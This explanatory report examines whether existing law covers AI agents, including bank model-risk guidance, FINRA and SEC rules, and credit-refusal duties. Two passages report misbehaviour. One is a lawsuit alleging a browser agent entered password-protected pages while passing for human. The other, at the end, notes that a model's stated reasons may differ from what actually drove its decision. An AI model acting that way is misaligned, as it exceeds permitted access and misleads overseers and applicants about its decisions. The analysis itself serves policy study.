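# Stretching existing regulation to cover AI agents versus writing new rules

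## What does it mean to stretch a rule to cover an AI agent?

An AI agent is a computer system that works towards a goal by taking actions of its own, such as searching the web, filling in forms, spending money, and writing and running software. Most of the law that might govern those actions predates AI agents. Legislators wrote the rules on banks, medical devices, consumer sales and defective products with people, machines and conventional software in mind. Regulators and courts now have to decide, field by field, how far those rules apply to agents. Stretching a rule means interpreting it to cover something its drafters did not have in mind, without changing its text. The alternative is to change the text or write a new rule.

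### Language models, foundation models and agents

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of writing how to continue text, so it can answer questions, draft letters or write computer code. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that serves as the base for many products, often those of other companies. California defined the term in a statute in 2025. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the definition covers models that are trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

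An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and takes several steps towards a goal, using tools such as a browser or a payment account, without a person having to check each step. If a traveller asks a chatbot for a trip to Lisbon on the first weekend of March for under 600 euros, it suggests options and the traveller does the booking. An agent given the same request opens the airline and hotel sites, compares the options, picks a flight, enters the passenger's details and pays with a stored card.

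Several companies may be involved in that one booking. One trained the foundation model, another built the agent on it, and a travel company put the agent on its website. The first two are developers and the third is the deployer, the company or person that puts a system to use. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that nearly all rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini foundation models. So the company that deals with the customer often did not make the model that makes the choices.

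Official definitions of an agent agree on the basics but differ in the details. In *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?*, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes agents as systems that act on their environment "with a degree of autonomy". It reserves the term "agentic AI" for several agents working together over longer periods. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets a stricter standard of "little to no human oversight". Australia's Digital Transformation Agency includes limits in its definition, saying that an agent acts "within assigned permissions and constraints". Read literally, that might exclude an agent that has exceeded its permissions. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a survey of eleven regulatory and industry frameworks, found a more general problem, which is that legal definitions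 conflate what a model can do with how a developer has built the system around it. When definitions are written into a statute, such differences can decide who has to obey it.

*Remote Labor Index* (2025), by researchers from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, introduced a test of how much paid work agents can do. It gives them real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That figure predates the upgraded model in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so agents can probably do more by now. These percentages can't be read as shares of anyone's job, because the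 projects in such tests are well defined and fairly self-contained and most jobs are not, as Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*. Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI's own working week in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

### The five parts of a regime

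A regime is a body of rules for one field, together with those who enforce them. Regimes of any size have five parts, which are easiest to see in a simple example. In Britain, the Weights and Measures Act 1985 governs the scale on a greengrocer's counter, among other things.

| Part | What it settles | The greengrocer's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Scope term | Whether the regime applies at all | Weighing or measuring equipment in use for trade |
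| Duty | What has to be true, or what someone has to do | The scale must not be "false or unjust" |
| Check | How anyone finds out | An inspector puts known weights on the scale and compares the reading |
| Responsible party | Who answers for a failure | The trader who uses it |
| Sanction | What follows from a failure | A fine, and forfeiture of the scale |

The same scale in a home kitchen is outside the regime because nobody uses it for trade. If the greengrocer replaced the scale with a camera that estimates the weight of a bag of apples from an image, a court could fairly easily read "weighing or measuring equipment" to include the camera, even though the drafters of 1985 were probably not thinking of cameras. The rest of the regime would then apply, because the camera gives a figure in grams that the inspector can still compare with a known weight.

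Suppose instead that the greengrocer hands the stall to an agent, which haggles with each customer and decides how many apples a fair price should buy. A determined lawyer might bring the agent within the scope term too, but the inspector would have no equivalent of a known weight for checking a haggled bargain, and it is unclear what "false or unjust" would mean for one. A rule whose scope term is stretched to cover something new can still fail to regulate it in practice if the duty or the check doesn't fit, or if it is unclear who answers for a breach.

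### Four ways a rule comes to cover something new

A court can read the words of an existing rule broadly. Its judgment binds the two sides, and in common-law countries such as Britain and the United States, a higher court's ruling also binds the courts below it. But judges have to wait for somebody to sue, a final answer can take years, and the losing side can appeal. In a case that the law firm Baker McKenzie describes, a large online marketplace sued the developer of a browser agent, alleging that the agent had entered password-protected pages through customers' accounts while passing for a human visitor. The trial court ordered a temporary stop under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking statute of 1986. It rejected, at least at that stage, the argument that an agent necessarily inherits its user's permission to enter a site. The order is on hold during the appeal.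 Even after an appeal court rules, a legislature that dislikes the reading can change the statute.

A regulator can act sooner by issuing guidance, its published interpretation of the law it enforces. It can do this in weeks or months, without a lawsuit or a vote. But guidance usually isn't legally binding, a court may disagree with it, and the next head of the agency can withdraw it as easily as the last one issued it. Firms tend to follow it anyway, because it shows them what inspectors will look for.

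FINRA, which supervises American brokerages, took this approach in its Regulatory Notice 24-09. The notice created no new obligations, as the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out. It referred firms to existing technology-neutral rules, which specify a result or conduct rather than a tool. Rohit Chopra, then director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, took the same position in 2023: "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." Guidance can also mark where a regulator thinks its rules stop. American bank regulators, for example, left agents out of their guidance on models. Cato worries that agencies will instead interpret their rules so zealously that they deter useful AI.

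Unlike guidance, a regulation is binding, though the two are easy to confuse. An American agency usually has to publish a draft and answer comments before issuing or changing a regulation, so regulation is closer to legislation than to guidance in both legal force and speed.

A legislature can amend the existing law. Courts must then apply the new text unless the legislature votes to undo it, a court strikes it down or a higher level of government overrides it. California made a small change of this kind in 2025. It kept the ordinary law of compensation for harm but barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Baker McKenzie notes that defendants can still raise other defences, including that the harm was not foreseeable or that the plaintiff shares the blame.

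The legislature can instead write a new law and choose all five parts afresh, but this is commonly the slowest route. California's first bill on the largest AI models passed in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, he then convened a group of experts, which reported in June 2025, and a much narrower bill focused on transparency, SB 53, followed. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and the state's Attorney General enforces its civil penalty (Morrison Foerster, 2025). A new law can also be too specific to last, because its drafters must describe a technology that is still changing. In the US Congress, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act of 2026 would, if passed, require consumer-facing agents to work under an authorisation that the user can limit and revoke, and to record what they do.

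In the United States, the choice between stretching a law and writing a new one also affects how easily Congress could override a state's rule. In 2025 Congress considered, and at first rejected, a moratorium on state AI laws. The proposals that Cato describes would have blocked only laws whose "primary purpose" is to regulate AI. They would probably have blocked a new state statute written for agents, but would have left in place a general fraud or discrimination law that a state had stretched to cover agents.

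### Checks before sale and liability after harm

Regimes also differ in when they apply. Some require a product to pass a check before anyone may sell or use it. The maker has to produce the evidence, and the rule applies before anyone gets hurt, but makers of harmless products bear the cost too. Such a check works when the maker can predict what the product will do and the product sold stays the same as the one inspected.

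Under a system of liability after harm, a company does not need permission to release a product or a list of its uses in advance. Someone who suffers a loss can sue, and must prove the loss, its cause and, in many cases, that the defendant was careless. The prospect of paying damages is supposed to make companies careful beforehand. This approach suits general-purpose products because the court considers only what went wrong in the case before it. But it acts only after someone has been harmed, and it works poorly when small losses are spread across many people, when the victim cannot trace the cause, or when the damage is more than the company can pay.

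Many fields use both checks before sale and liability afterwards. A new drug needs approval, and its manufacturer can still be sued. For the booking agent, a check before sale might mean running it through a thousand sample trips. Liability would mean waiting for the first stranded traveller to sue, then deciding which of three companies should pay.

### Autonomy and non-numeric output

Two features of agents cause most of the trouble for old rules. One is autonomy, meaning that agents run without a person in the loop. Staufer and colleagues observe that a chatbot often does harm when a person acts on what it produces, whereas an agent can do harm directly, for instance by breaking into a website. Old rules rely heavily on the person in between. Consumer statutes assume a human buyer who reads the disclosures and then decides, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial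 Intelligence*, but a traveller whose agent booked a non-refundable fare never saw the warning on the page. The law of compensation, meanwhile, traditionally looks for a clear link between someone's intention and the outcome.

Staufer and colleagues borrow a scale that grades an agent's autonomy by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. A rule that relies on human review may therefore work well for an agent that asks for approval before making a payment, but stop working once the user turns off that approval step. Few older regimes define their scope in a way that would distinguish the two cases.

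The other feature is non-numeric output. An agent produces text or actions rather than an estimate that someone can later compare with a measured value. A conventional bank model might predict that 3% of a group of borrowers will default, and a year later the bank can count how many did. There is no such number for the weekend in Lisbon. Two competent agents might book different trips, both good, and one agent might book different trips on different days. A trip can also go wrong in ways that nobody listed beforehand, such as a connection through a country where the traveller needs a visa. An inspector can still test an agent, but somebody first has to decide what counts as a mistake. That decision was mostly unnecessary under older regimes for software and instruments, because error could be calculated.

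Sources disagree on whether general law already covers AI agents. Baker McKenzie argues that it largely does, because agents move AI "from content into conduct", where the law of contract, compensation and computer access has long applied. It says responsibility will generally fall on the people and companies behind the agent. Cato likewise argues that many of the feared harms, including fraud and discrimination, are already illegal whatever tool the wrongdoer uses, though it grants that some existing rules may fit badly. The Regulatory Review disagrees, saying that existing legal frameworks "do not account for autonomous AI agents". The scholars it surveys propose changes ranging from refining the law of compensation to rebuilding the law of agency.

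The two camps are partly talking about different parts of a regime. Those who think the law already applies tend to point to the scope term, which is wide in a technology-neutral rule, while the doubters point to duties and responsible parties. The E-SIGN Act, an American statute of 2000, supports both. It defines an "electronic agent" as an automated means of initiating an action without review by an individual, which Baker McKenzie think is broad enough to cover today's AI agents. It also provides that nobody may deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, "so long as" the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind, meaning that the law treats the action as that person's own. The Act leaves courts room to decide when an action is attributable. So the Lisbon ticket is not void merely because software bought it, but a court would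 have to decide whether the traveller must pay for it if the agent chose the wrong weekend.

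## Do the rules for bank models cover language models and agents?

Banks use computer models to estimate how many borrowers will stop paying, what a bond is worth or how much a trading desk could lose in a bad week. A faulty estimate can cost a bank a lot before anyone notices, so supervisors expect banks to treat their models as a source of risk and to check them, which is called model risk management. In the United States, these expectations apply to whatever counts as a "model", but since April 2026 the federal agencies have expressly excluded agentic AI and generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content.

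### What supervisors asked for in 2011

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), better known as SR 11-7, was the main text on bank models for fifteen years. The Federal Reserve wrote it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, adopted it in 2017. The guidance was a response to the 2008 financial crisis, according to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker. Banks had relied on models that underestimated how many investments could fail together, and too few people inside the banks had challenged the results.

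Under SR 11-7, a bank keeps an inventory of its models, including those in development and those recently retired. People who neither built nor use a model validate it in three ways. They assess its conceptual soundness, checking whether the design makes sense and whether evidence supports the choice of method and variables. They monitor it in use, because customers and markets change and staff may start using it for something its developers never intended. They also carry out outcomes analysis, which compares the model's output with what actually happened. A common form of this is back-testing, in which validators compare the model's forecasts with actual results for a period that the developers did not use to build it.

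All of this depends on what the agencies call "effective challenge", which means that informed, objective people must examine the model critically and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. The agencies also expected banks to review every model at least once a year.

### Whether a language model counted as a "model"

SR 11-7 defined a model as a "quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into "quantitative estimates". The inputs could be expert judgements, provided that the output was "quantitative in nature". In a footnote, the agencies excluded more qualitative approaches from the guidance but added that these "should also be subject to a rigorous control process".

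A program that predicts default rates fits this definition easily, but a language model that drafts letters does not. One could still argue that the language model is a statistical method whose immediate output is numerical, because it calculates a probability for each possible next word, or piece of a word, and builds its text by choosing among the likelier ones. But that argument would also cover the word suggestions on a phone keyboard, and a bank that sends the letter never looks at the probabilities. The case for including a language model is much stronger when a bank asks it for a figure, such as the chance that a firm will default, estimated from its business plan.

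Banks disagreed about whether to stretch the definition to cover language models, and no supervisor had settled which of them was right. Of 13 banks canvassed for *Risk Management*, a section of the trade publication Risk.net, only Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated language models by default. The others, including Citi and JP Morgan, decided according to the level of risk. According to *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, also on Risk.net, most banks in practice classed Microsoft's assistant Copilot and similar applications as productivity tools, so they didn't have to validate the software and could give it to staff quickly. This narrower reading of the definition was also cheaper, which probably made it more appealing.

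### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. Its definition of a model still ends in "quantitative estimates". Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, notes that a model must now also be "complex", that "mathematical" theories are no longer included, and that simple arithmetic and rule-based software are expressly excluded.

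On that wording alone, the guidance would probably not have covered a language model that writes letters, but would have covered one that estimates default rates. Footnote 3 excludes both. The agencies give as their reason that generative and agentic AI models are "novel and rapidly evolving", but they define neither term. Other kinds of AI, such as a conventional machine-learning model that scores payments for fraud, remain covered. Oddly, if a bank replaces its conventional model for estimating default rates with a language model that gives the same kind of percentage, the guidance no longer applies, even though the bank could back-test both models in the same way.

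In the footnote, the agencies say only that a bank should use its existing risk management to decide how to control tools that fall outside the guidance. This is weaker than the 2011 footnote, in which they at least asked for rigour.

SR 26-2 is also lighter than the old guidance for the models it does cover. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank with unusually complex models may need it too. According to Orrick, the earlier threshold was $1 billion. SR 26-2 gives less detail on back-testing and validator independence, and *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, by the consultancy Patomak, adds that the new guidance drops the annual review and the term "model owner". A bank that voluntarily applied SR 26-2 to its agents would get less help from it than from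 the old guidance.

The agencies write that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", meaning an examiner's formal finding that a bank must fix something. In another footnote, they keep their power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. Banks must avoid unsafe practices whatever tools they use, so a bank that loses money through careless use of an agent can still face action. The exclusion therefore changes a bank's legal exposure less than one might expect, but banks that use agents lack an agreed description of careful use.

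The American Banker piece argues that such documents have more legal force. It points out that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found SR 11-7 to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act, and infers that SR 11-7 carried full supervisory weight whatever its label. That inference goes too far, because the Act defines "rule" broadly to decide which documents an agency must send to Congress, and guidance can meet that definition without binding any bank.

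### Back-testing a default model and a complaints agent

Suppose a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 loans, or 200, will default within a year. If the loans default independently of each other, the standard deviation, a measure of how far the count usually differs from 200 by chance, is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14. If the model is correct, the count will fall between 172 and 228 in about 95 years out of 100. If the bank instead counts 310 defaults, the model fails, because that is 110 more than predicted, or nearly eight standard deviations.

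A careful validator would question the assumption of independence, because a recession hits many borrowers at once. Even a correlation of 0.001 between any two loans' defaults, on a scale where 1 means that they always default together, would raise the standard deviation to about 46 and shrink the gap to 2.4 standard deviations. The model would still look doubtful, but a bad year would be a possible explanation. So back-testing also calls for judgement about how surprising 310 defaults are, although the count itself is not in dispute.

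Now suppose the same bank uses an agent to answer complaints about fees. The agent reads each complaint, looks up the account, decides whether to refund the fee and writes to the customer. It handles 10,000 complaints a year.

| Step in the back-test | Default model | Complaints agent |
|---|---|---|
| Record the forecast | 2% of loans will default | There is none; the agent produces a letter and perhaps a refund |
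| Define the outcome | For example, 90 days without payment | Somebody has to decide what makes a reply wrong |
| Observe the outcome | 310 loans default | No later event shows which replies were wrong |
| Calculate the spread due to chance | 14 loans | Possible once the bank chooses an error rate it will tolerate |
| Compare | 110 too many, so the model fails | Possible only with somebody's marks in place of outcomes |

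The agent makes no forecast, but the bank can set a tolerated error rate instead. The observed outcome is much harder to replace, because a wrong reply looks much like a right one until somebody examines it.

The bank could count the complaints that customers reopen, but a customer who gave up after the agent wrongly refused them would count as a success. It could instead have staff mark a sample of replies. Suppose the bank tolerates errors in 2% of replies, and a reviewer finds 16 wrong ones among 500. A 2% error rate would give 10 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3, so the result is borderline. The arithmetic is the same as for the loans. But if a second reviewer disagrees with the first on only 5% of the replies, they disagree on 25, which is more than the number of errors the first one found, so whether the agent passes may depend on who marks the sample.

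An agent may also answer the same complaint differently on different days. *Rethinking model validation for GenAI governance* explains that validators have long assumed a model gives the same output for the same inputs. Informa Connect, a conference organiser, recommends that validators run the same question many times and study the spread of the answers, along with measures such as completeness and faithfulness. Repeated runs would reveal an agent that refunds a fee on Monday and refuses it on Tuesday, but they would catch one that is wrong every day only if somebody had first decided what the right answer was. Regulators who test medical devices by benchmark face the same difficulty.

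The other parts of the 2011 guidance carry over to the agent better. The bank can list it in an inventory, although *Risk Management* reports that banks are dealing with hundreds if not thousands of new applications. The bank can also monitor refunds from month to month. An independent colleague can challenge the agent by trying to talk it into refunding a fee that the customer owes. Conceptual soundness carries over only in part, because the bank can review the agent's instructions and permissions but has little insight into why the underlying model picks one reply over another.

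### Models that banks buy

That difficulty is worse when a vendor owns the model, as is usually the case with an agent. In 2011 the agencies expected banks to validate purchased models the same way as their own. They keep that principle in SR 26-2 but acknowledge that a vendor may not share its code, data or methodology. They suggest that the bank learn what it can about the product's design, development data and performance, keep comparing its output with actual outcomes, and document any changes made to suit the bank's business.

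For a conventional product this works fairly well. A bank that buys credit scores may never see the formula, but it can compensate by back-testing the scores against its own borrowers' defaults. With a vendor's agent, the bank can't see how the product works and has no outcomes to test it against. The vendor may also update the foundation model after the bank has tested the agent, leaving the bank with results for a product it no longer uses.

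In a March 2026 paper described in *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk executive at Citi, argues that banks should formally class both the generative system and each application built on it as models and validate them before use. The head of AI at a large global bank told Risk.net, "You cannot validate a foundation model." That objection is understandable, and Sharma agrees that validating one in the traditional sense is difficult. But he seems right about applications, because a bank can find out how its own complaints agent handles fees without knowing how the foundation model will behave in every possible use.

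Sharma accepts that this validation can't be as exhaustive as for a conventional model, and would add other controls, including a library of approved prompts and human review, which he considers the most important control. These controls suit an assistant that drafts text for an employee better than they suit an agent, because a bank that has a person approve every refund loses much of the benefit of using an agent. Sharma writes that his recommendation is based on testing, but he has kept the results confidential, so other banks can't judge how well the approach works.

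Rules on suppliers may eventually matter more here than rules on models. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) opened a consultation in September on how banks should manage the risks of dealing with outside companies. Such guidance could apply to a vendor's agent without anyone having to decide whether the agent is a model.

### Wider definitions in Britain and Canada

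Other supervisors define "model" more broadly. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its statement SS1/23 in 2023, and it took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Its definition resembles the American one of 2011, but the output may be qualitative as well as quantitative. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions goes further in Guideline E-23, which was finalized in 2025 and takes effect in May 2027. Its definition names AI and machine-learning methods and requires only that a model process input data to generate results.

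A bank under either text would struggle to argue that its complaints agent falls outside the definition of a model because it writes letters. It would have to list the agent, make somebody responsible for it and have someone independent validate it, with more effort where the risk is higher. The wider wording settles whether the rules cover the agent, but it doesn't make the agent's work easier to check. A validator in London or Toronto can't tell which of the 10,000 replies were wrong any better than one in New York can. The wording does oblige the bank to choose a standard and defend it to a supervisor, which is useful. It also covers many trivial tools, and the bank has to spend time deciding which ones are trivial.

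### Were the agencies right to leave agents out?

The best reason for the exclusion is that a badly fitting check can be worse than none. If supervisors had insisted on back-testing for complaints agents, banks would have produced documents that looked like back-tests, and managers might have trusted them. The American Banker piece criticizes SR 26-2 as a whole, but accepts that rigidly applying the old guidance to language models was slowing thoughtful deployment and that the agencies were right to stop it.

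Some other arguments concern timing and proportion. According to Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, regulators have signalled that the technology is moving too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, although banks still have to deal with the risks. Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*, reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours a lighter touch for low-risk uses of AI. Risk.net adds that supervisors often let banks work out their own methods for a new risk and then turn the best practice into guidance, which is how SR 11-7 came about. That precedent is less reassuring than it sounds, because practice on bank models matured in the years before 2008 and supervisors learned partly from the crash.

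These arguments justify dropping the back-test, but they give much less reason to drop the rest of the guidance. An inventory, a responsible person and an independent challenger are useful for any tool that can move customers' money, and none of them requires the tool to produce a numerical output. The agencies could have kept agents in scope and excused them from the parts that don't fit. They already accept in SR 26-2 that validation may differ from model to model, and that comparing a model with other models is sometimes more practical than examining its theory. Novelty is also an awkward reason for an exclusion, because nothing determines when agents stop being novel.

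The Alliance for Innovative Regulation and Google Cloud advocate continuing to use established model risk frameworks for generative AI. Google sells AI to banks, and familiar rules probably make that easier, so its support is weak evidence that the frameworks work. But it suggests that at least one large vendor finds them acceptable.

The American Banker piece also warns that when one agent's output becomes the next one's input, a mistake can spread through a whole process. It argues that SR 11-7 governed individual models, which is a little unfair. In SR 11-7 the agencies also told banks to manage model risk in the aggregate, and in SR 26-2 they mention interactions and dependencies among models. The guidance already addressed risk across models, but footnote 3 keeps it from applying to chained agents.

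### What examiners ask now

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, said the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future". The request would cover model risk management generally and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. The American Bankers Association's ABA Banking Journal (2026) carried a statement welcoming the plan. There is no clear sign that the agencies had issued the request by early December, so its questions remain unknown.

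Examiners did not wait for it. By the summer, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking about AI governance, vendors and kill switches in routine examinations, according to *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026). State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, have started too. In September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). That month state attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies' exclusion, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

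On 4 November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of AI, which it now calls "Super Intelligence", following an executive order. The framework is meant mainly for generative and agentic systems, which footnote 3 left out. The OCC suggests grading each use, whether or not its output is a number, by the possible consequences of failure, how much agency the bank hands over and how closely people oversee it. Under this approach, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may deserve more attention than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

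The OCC's framework offers the ideas of 2011 as suggestions. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), some principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for these systems, and a bank may adapt its checks to outputs that vary and to models that a vendor keeps updating. The firm stresses that the framework sets no expectations for banks and contains no enforceable standards. An OCC examiner can ask who is responsible for the complaints agent, what it may refund without approval and who has tried to trick it. But if the answers are poor, the examiner has no guidance on models to cite and would have to show an unsafe or unsound practice or a breach of another law, such as the rules on credit and payments.

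## What do other financial rules require when an agent advises, decides on credit or pays?

American bank regulators left agents out of their guidance on models, but the rules for particular financial activities still apply when an agent performs those activities. A brokerage must supervise the advice it gives, a lender must explain why it refused a loan, and a bank must refund some payments that its customer did not authorise. The wording that defines the scope of these rules rarely excludes agents, but several are based on the assumption that a person made the decision or gave the permission.

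### Advice and trading

FINRA's rules on supervision, communications, record-keeping and fair dealing are technology-neutral and can all apply when a firm uses generative AI, according to its *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025). Suppose a brokerage's AI agent advises a retired customer to move $100,000 from an index fund into one the brokerage runs, and then places the trades.

FINRA's Rule 3110 requires a firm to have a "reasonably designed" supervisory system tailored to its business. This requirement can be applied to an agent fairly easily. The firm can restrict which funds the agent may recommend and have a qualified employee review a sample of its conversations. However, the firm may not learn that its system wasn't reasonable until an examiner objects to it.

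Record-keeping is less straightforward. The firm must keep the agent's message to the customer, which is a business communication, and the record of the order. But the agent may also have searched for funds, pulled data and rejected alternatives. According to a law firm's commentary, Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 oversight report signals a supervisory reckoning for autonomous AI*, firms must be able to reconstruct that whole chain, and keeping the outputs alone is not enough. FINRA itself only warns that multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace and suggests that firms consider how to track what agents do. Its January 2026 post on agents, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, disclaims any new requirement or interpretation. Snell & Wilmer's advice is still prudent, because a firm that kept only the final message would struggle to show that it had supervised the agent.

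Regulation Best Interest, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2019, also protects the customer. A brokerage must have a reasonable basis for believing that any recommendation it makes to a retail customer is in that customer's best interest. The regulation applies to the brokerage as well as its staff, so the firm can't avoid this duty by letting software make the recommendation.

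Its provisions on conflicts of interest fit agents less well. A brokerage must disclose or eliminate its conflicts, and it must also mitigate any that give "a natural person" on its staff an incentive to put the firm first. The duty to mitigate clearly covers a human adviser who gets a bonus for selling the in-house fund but, at least on a literal reading, not an agent that its developer has tuned to bring in revenue, because the agent isn't a natural person. The agent's recommendation must still be in the customer's interest, but the firm may be able to disclose the incentive without mitigating it. FINRA lists poorly designed reward functions among the risks of agents. SEC examiners plan a new round of reviews under Regulation Best Interest, according to *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026).

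FINRA became more specific in its next annual report, published on 7 December 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) says that a quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA suggests that firms give agents narrow access to their systems, keep detailed activity logs and decide who has the authority to shut an agent down. It also suggests keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems. A brokerage that followed this suggestion could let its agent advise the retired customer but not place the trades. FINRA's non-binding advice on how to comply with its rules treats an agent quite differently from an employee, though the rules themselves may be neutral about technology.

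These rules offer little protection when customers bring their own agents. Suppose the retired customer asks a software company's general-purpose agent to manage the account. The brokerage only carries out orders and makes no recommendation, so Regulation Best Interest doesn't apply. The software company would owe the customer duties if it counted as an investment adviser, which depends largely on whether it is in the business of giving advice about securities for pay. A company whose agent also handles travel, email and other tasks could plausibly argue that it isn't.

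### The rule that the SEC did not make

The SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in July 2023. It aimed to stop brokerages and advisers from using predictive data analytics, AI and similar technologies to influence investors in ways that harmed the investors and benefited the firm, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025). Firms would have had to eliminate such a conflict or neutralise its effect, and disclosing it would not have been enough.

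The proposal avoided the problem bank regulators had with the word "model". Shustak Reynolds & Partners' *SEC Withdraws Several Proposed Regulations* quotes its scope term, which included any analytical function and any "algorithm, model, correlation matrix, or similar method or process". Nothing in that list has to produce a number, so the proposal would have covered an agent that recommends funds. Read literally, it would also have covered an adviser's spreadsheet. The Insured Retirement Institute, an industry association, objected that the burdens were broad and prescriptive and could discourage innovation, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*.

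The objection to the proposal's breadth was fair, but it was a reason to narrow the rule rather than withdraw it. The SEC could, for instance, have extended the existing duty to mitigate incentives so that it covered any system that makes recommendations for the firm, not only natural persons. Instead, it withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, along with 13 others. The SEC's notice of withdrawal, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), commits the agency to issuing a new proposal if it returns to the subject. The rule had never taken effect, so the withdrawal changed nobody's duties.

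### Reasons for refusing credit

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American statute of the 1970s, a lender that turns down an applicant must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. In its official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Act, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

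The CFPB issued two circulars on how this duty applies to complex algorithms. In the first, from 2022, it said that a lender is not excused because its algorithm is complicated. The second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), covers the Bureau's sample checklist of common reasons. A lender may not tick the nearest box if the real reason is missing from the list. If an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, the lender probably breaks the law by writing "insufficient projected income", even if the lender treats profession as a guide to future income. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the lender may have to name the type of shop.

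The duty also applies to "black-box" models, so a lender can't lawfully refuse people using a model it doesn't understand well enough to explain. This is one of the stricter requirements that existing financial rules place on an agent.

In *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law*, two lawyers, Mogilnicki and Stein (2023), complained that the second circular departed from the law and created uncertainty. The first complaint is hard to accept, because the circular largely repeats the official interpretation. They have a better case on how specific a lender's reasons must be. The official interpretation accepts "length of residence" as a reason, so it doesn't obviously require a lender to name the kind of shop.

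On 12 May 2025 the CFPB, under new leadership, withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It said that it would now issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced compliance burdens, that it was cutting back enforcement, and that nobody had good grounds for relying on non-binding documents. It did not criticise the reasoning of either circular, and it described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

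The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC 2025) stresses how little of the law changed. The Act, Regulation B and the official interpretation all stand, and the Bureau can't easily withdraw the interpretation because it went through public notice and comment. A court may also still find the reasoning in the Bureau's withdrawn circulars persuasive, as courts occasionally have with other withdrawn guidance. NCLC's view seems correct, though it is the one you would expect from a group writing for lawyers who sue lenders. A lender that uses an agent to decide on credit has the same duty as before May 2025. It has less reason to fear the Bureau, but applicants can still sue and state officials can still act.

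### Is the stated reason the real one?

A lender that uses a conventional credit score can calculate its reasons for refusing an applicant. One method accepted by the official interpretation of Regulation B is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed. In this invented example, the applicant has 65 points and the pass mark is 110.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among those who just passed | Shortfall |
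|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 15 | 45 | 30 |
| Income | 40 | 55 | 15 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 12 | 2 |

The lender would give late payments as the first reason and income as the second. Both reasons come from the calculation that produced the refusal, so they describe what the scoring system did.

A language model has no such table of points. It reads the application and writes "refuse", and if the lender asks why, it writes an explanation. That explanation is only a likely continuation of the text, and "income too low" is likely after a loan refusal whether or not income made the difference. Asking the model to reason before deciding only partly helps, because the decision can still depend on something the written reasoning leaves out.

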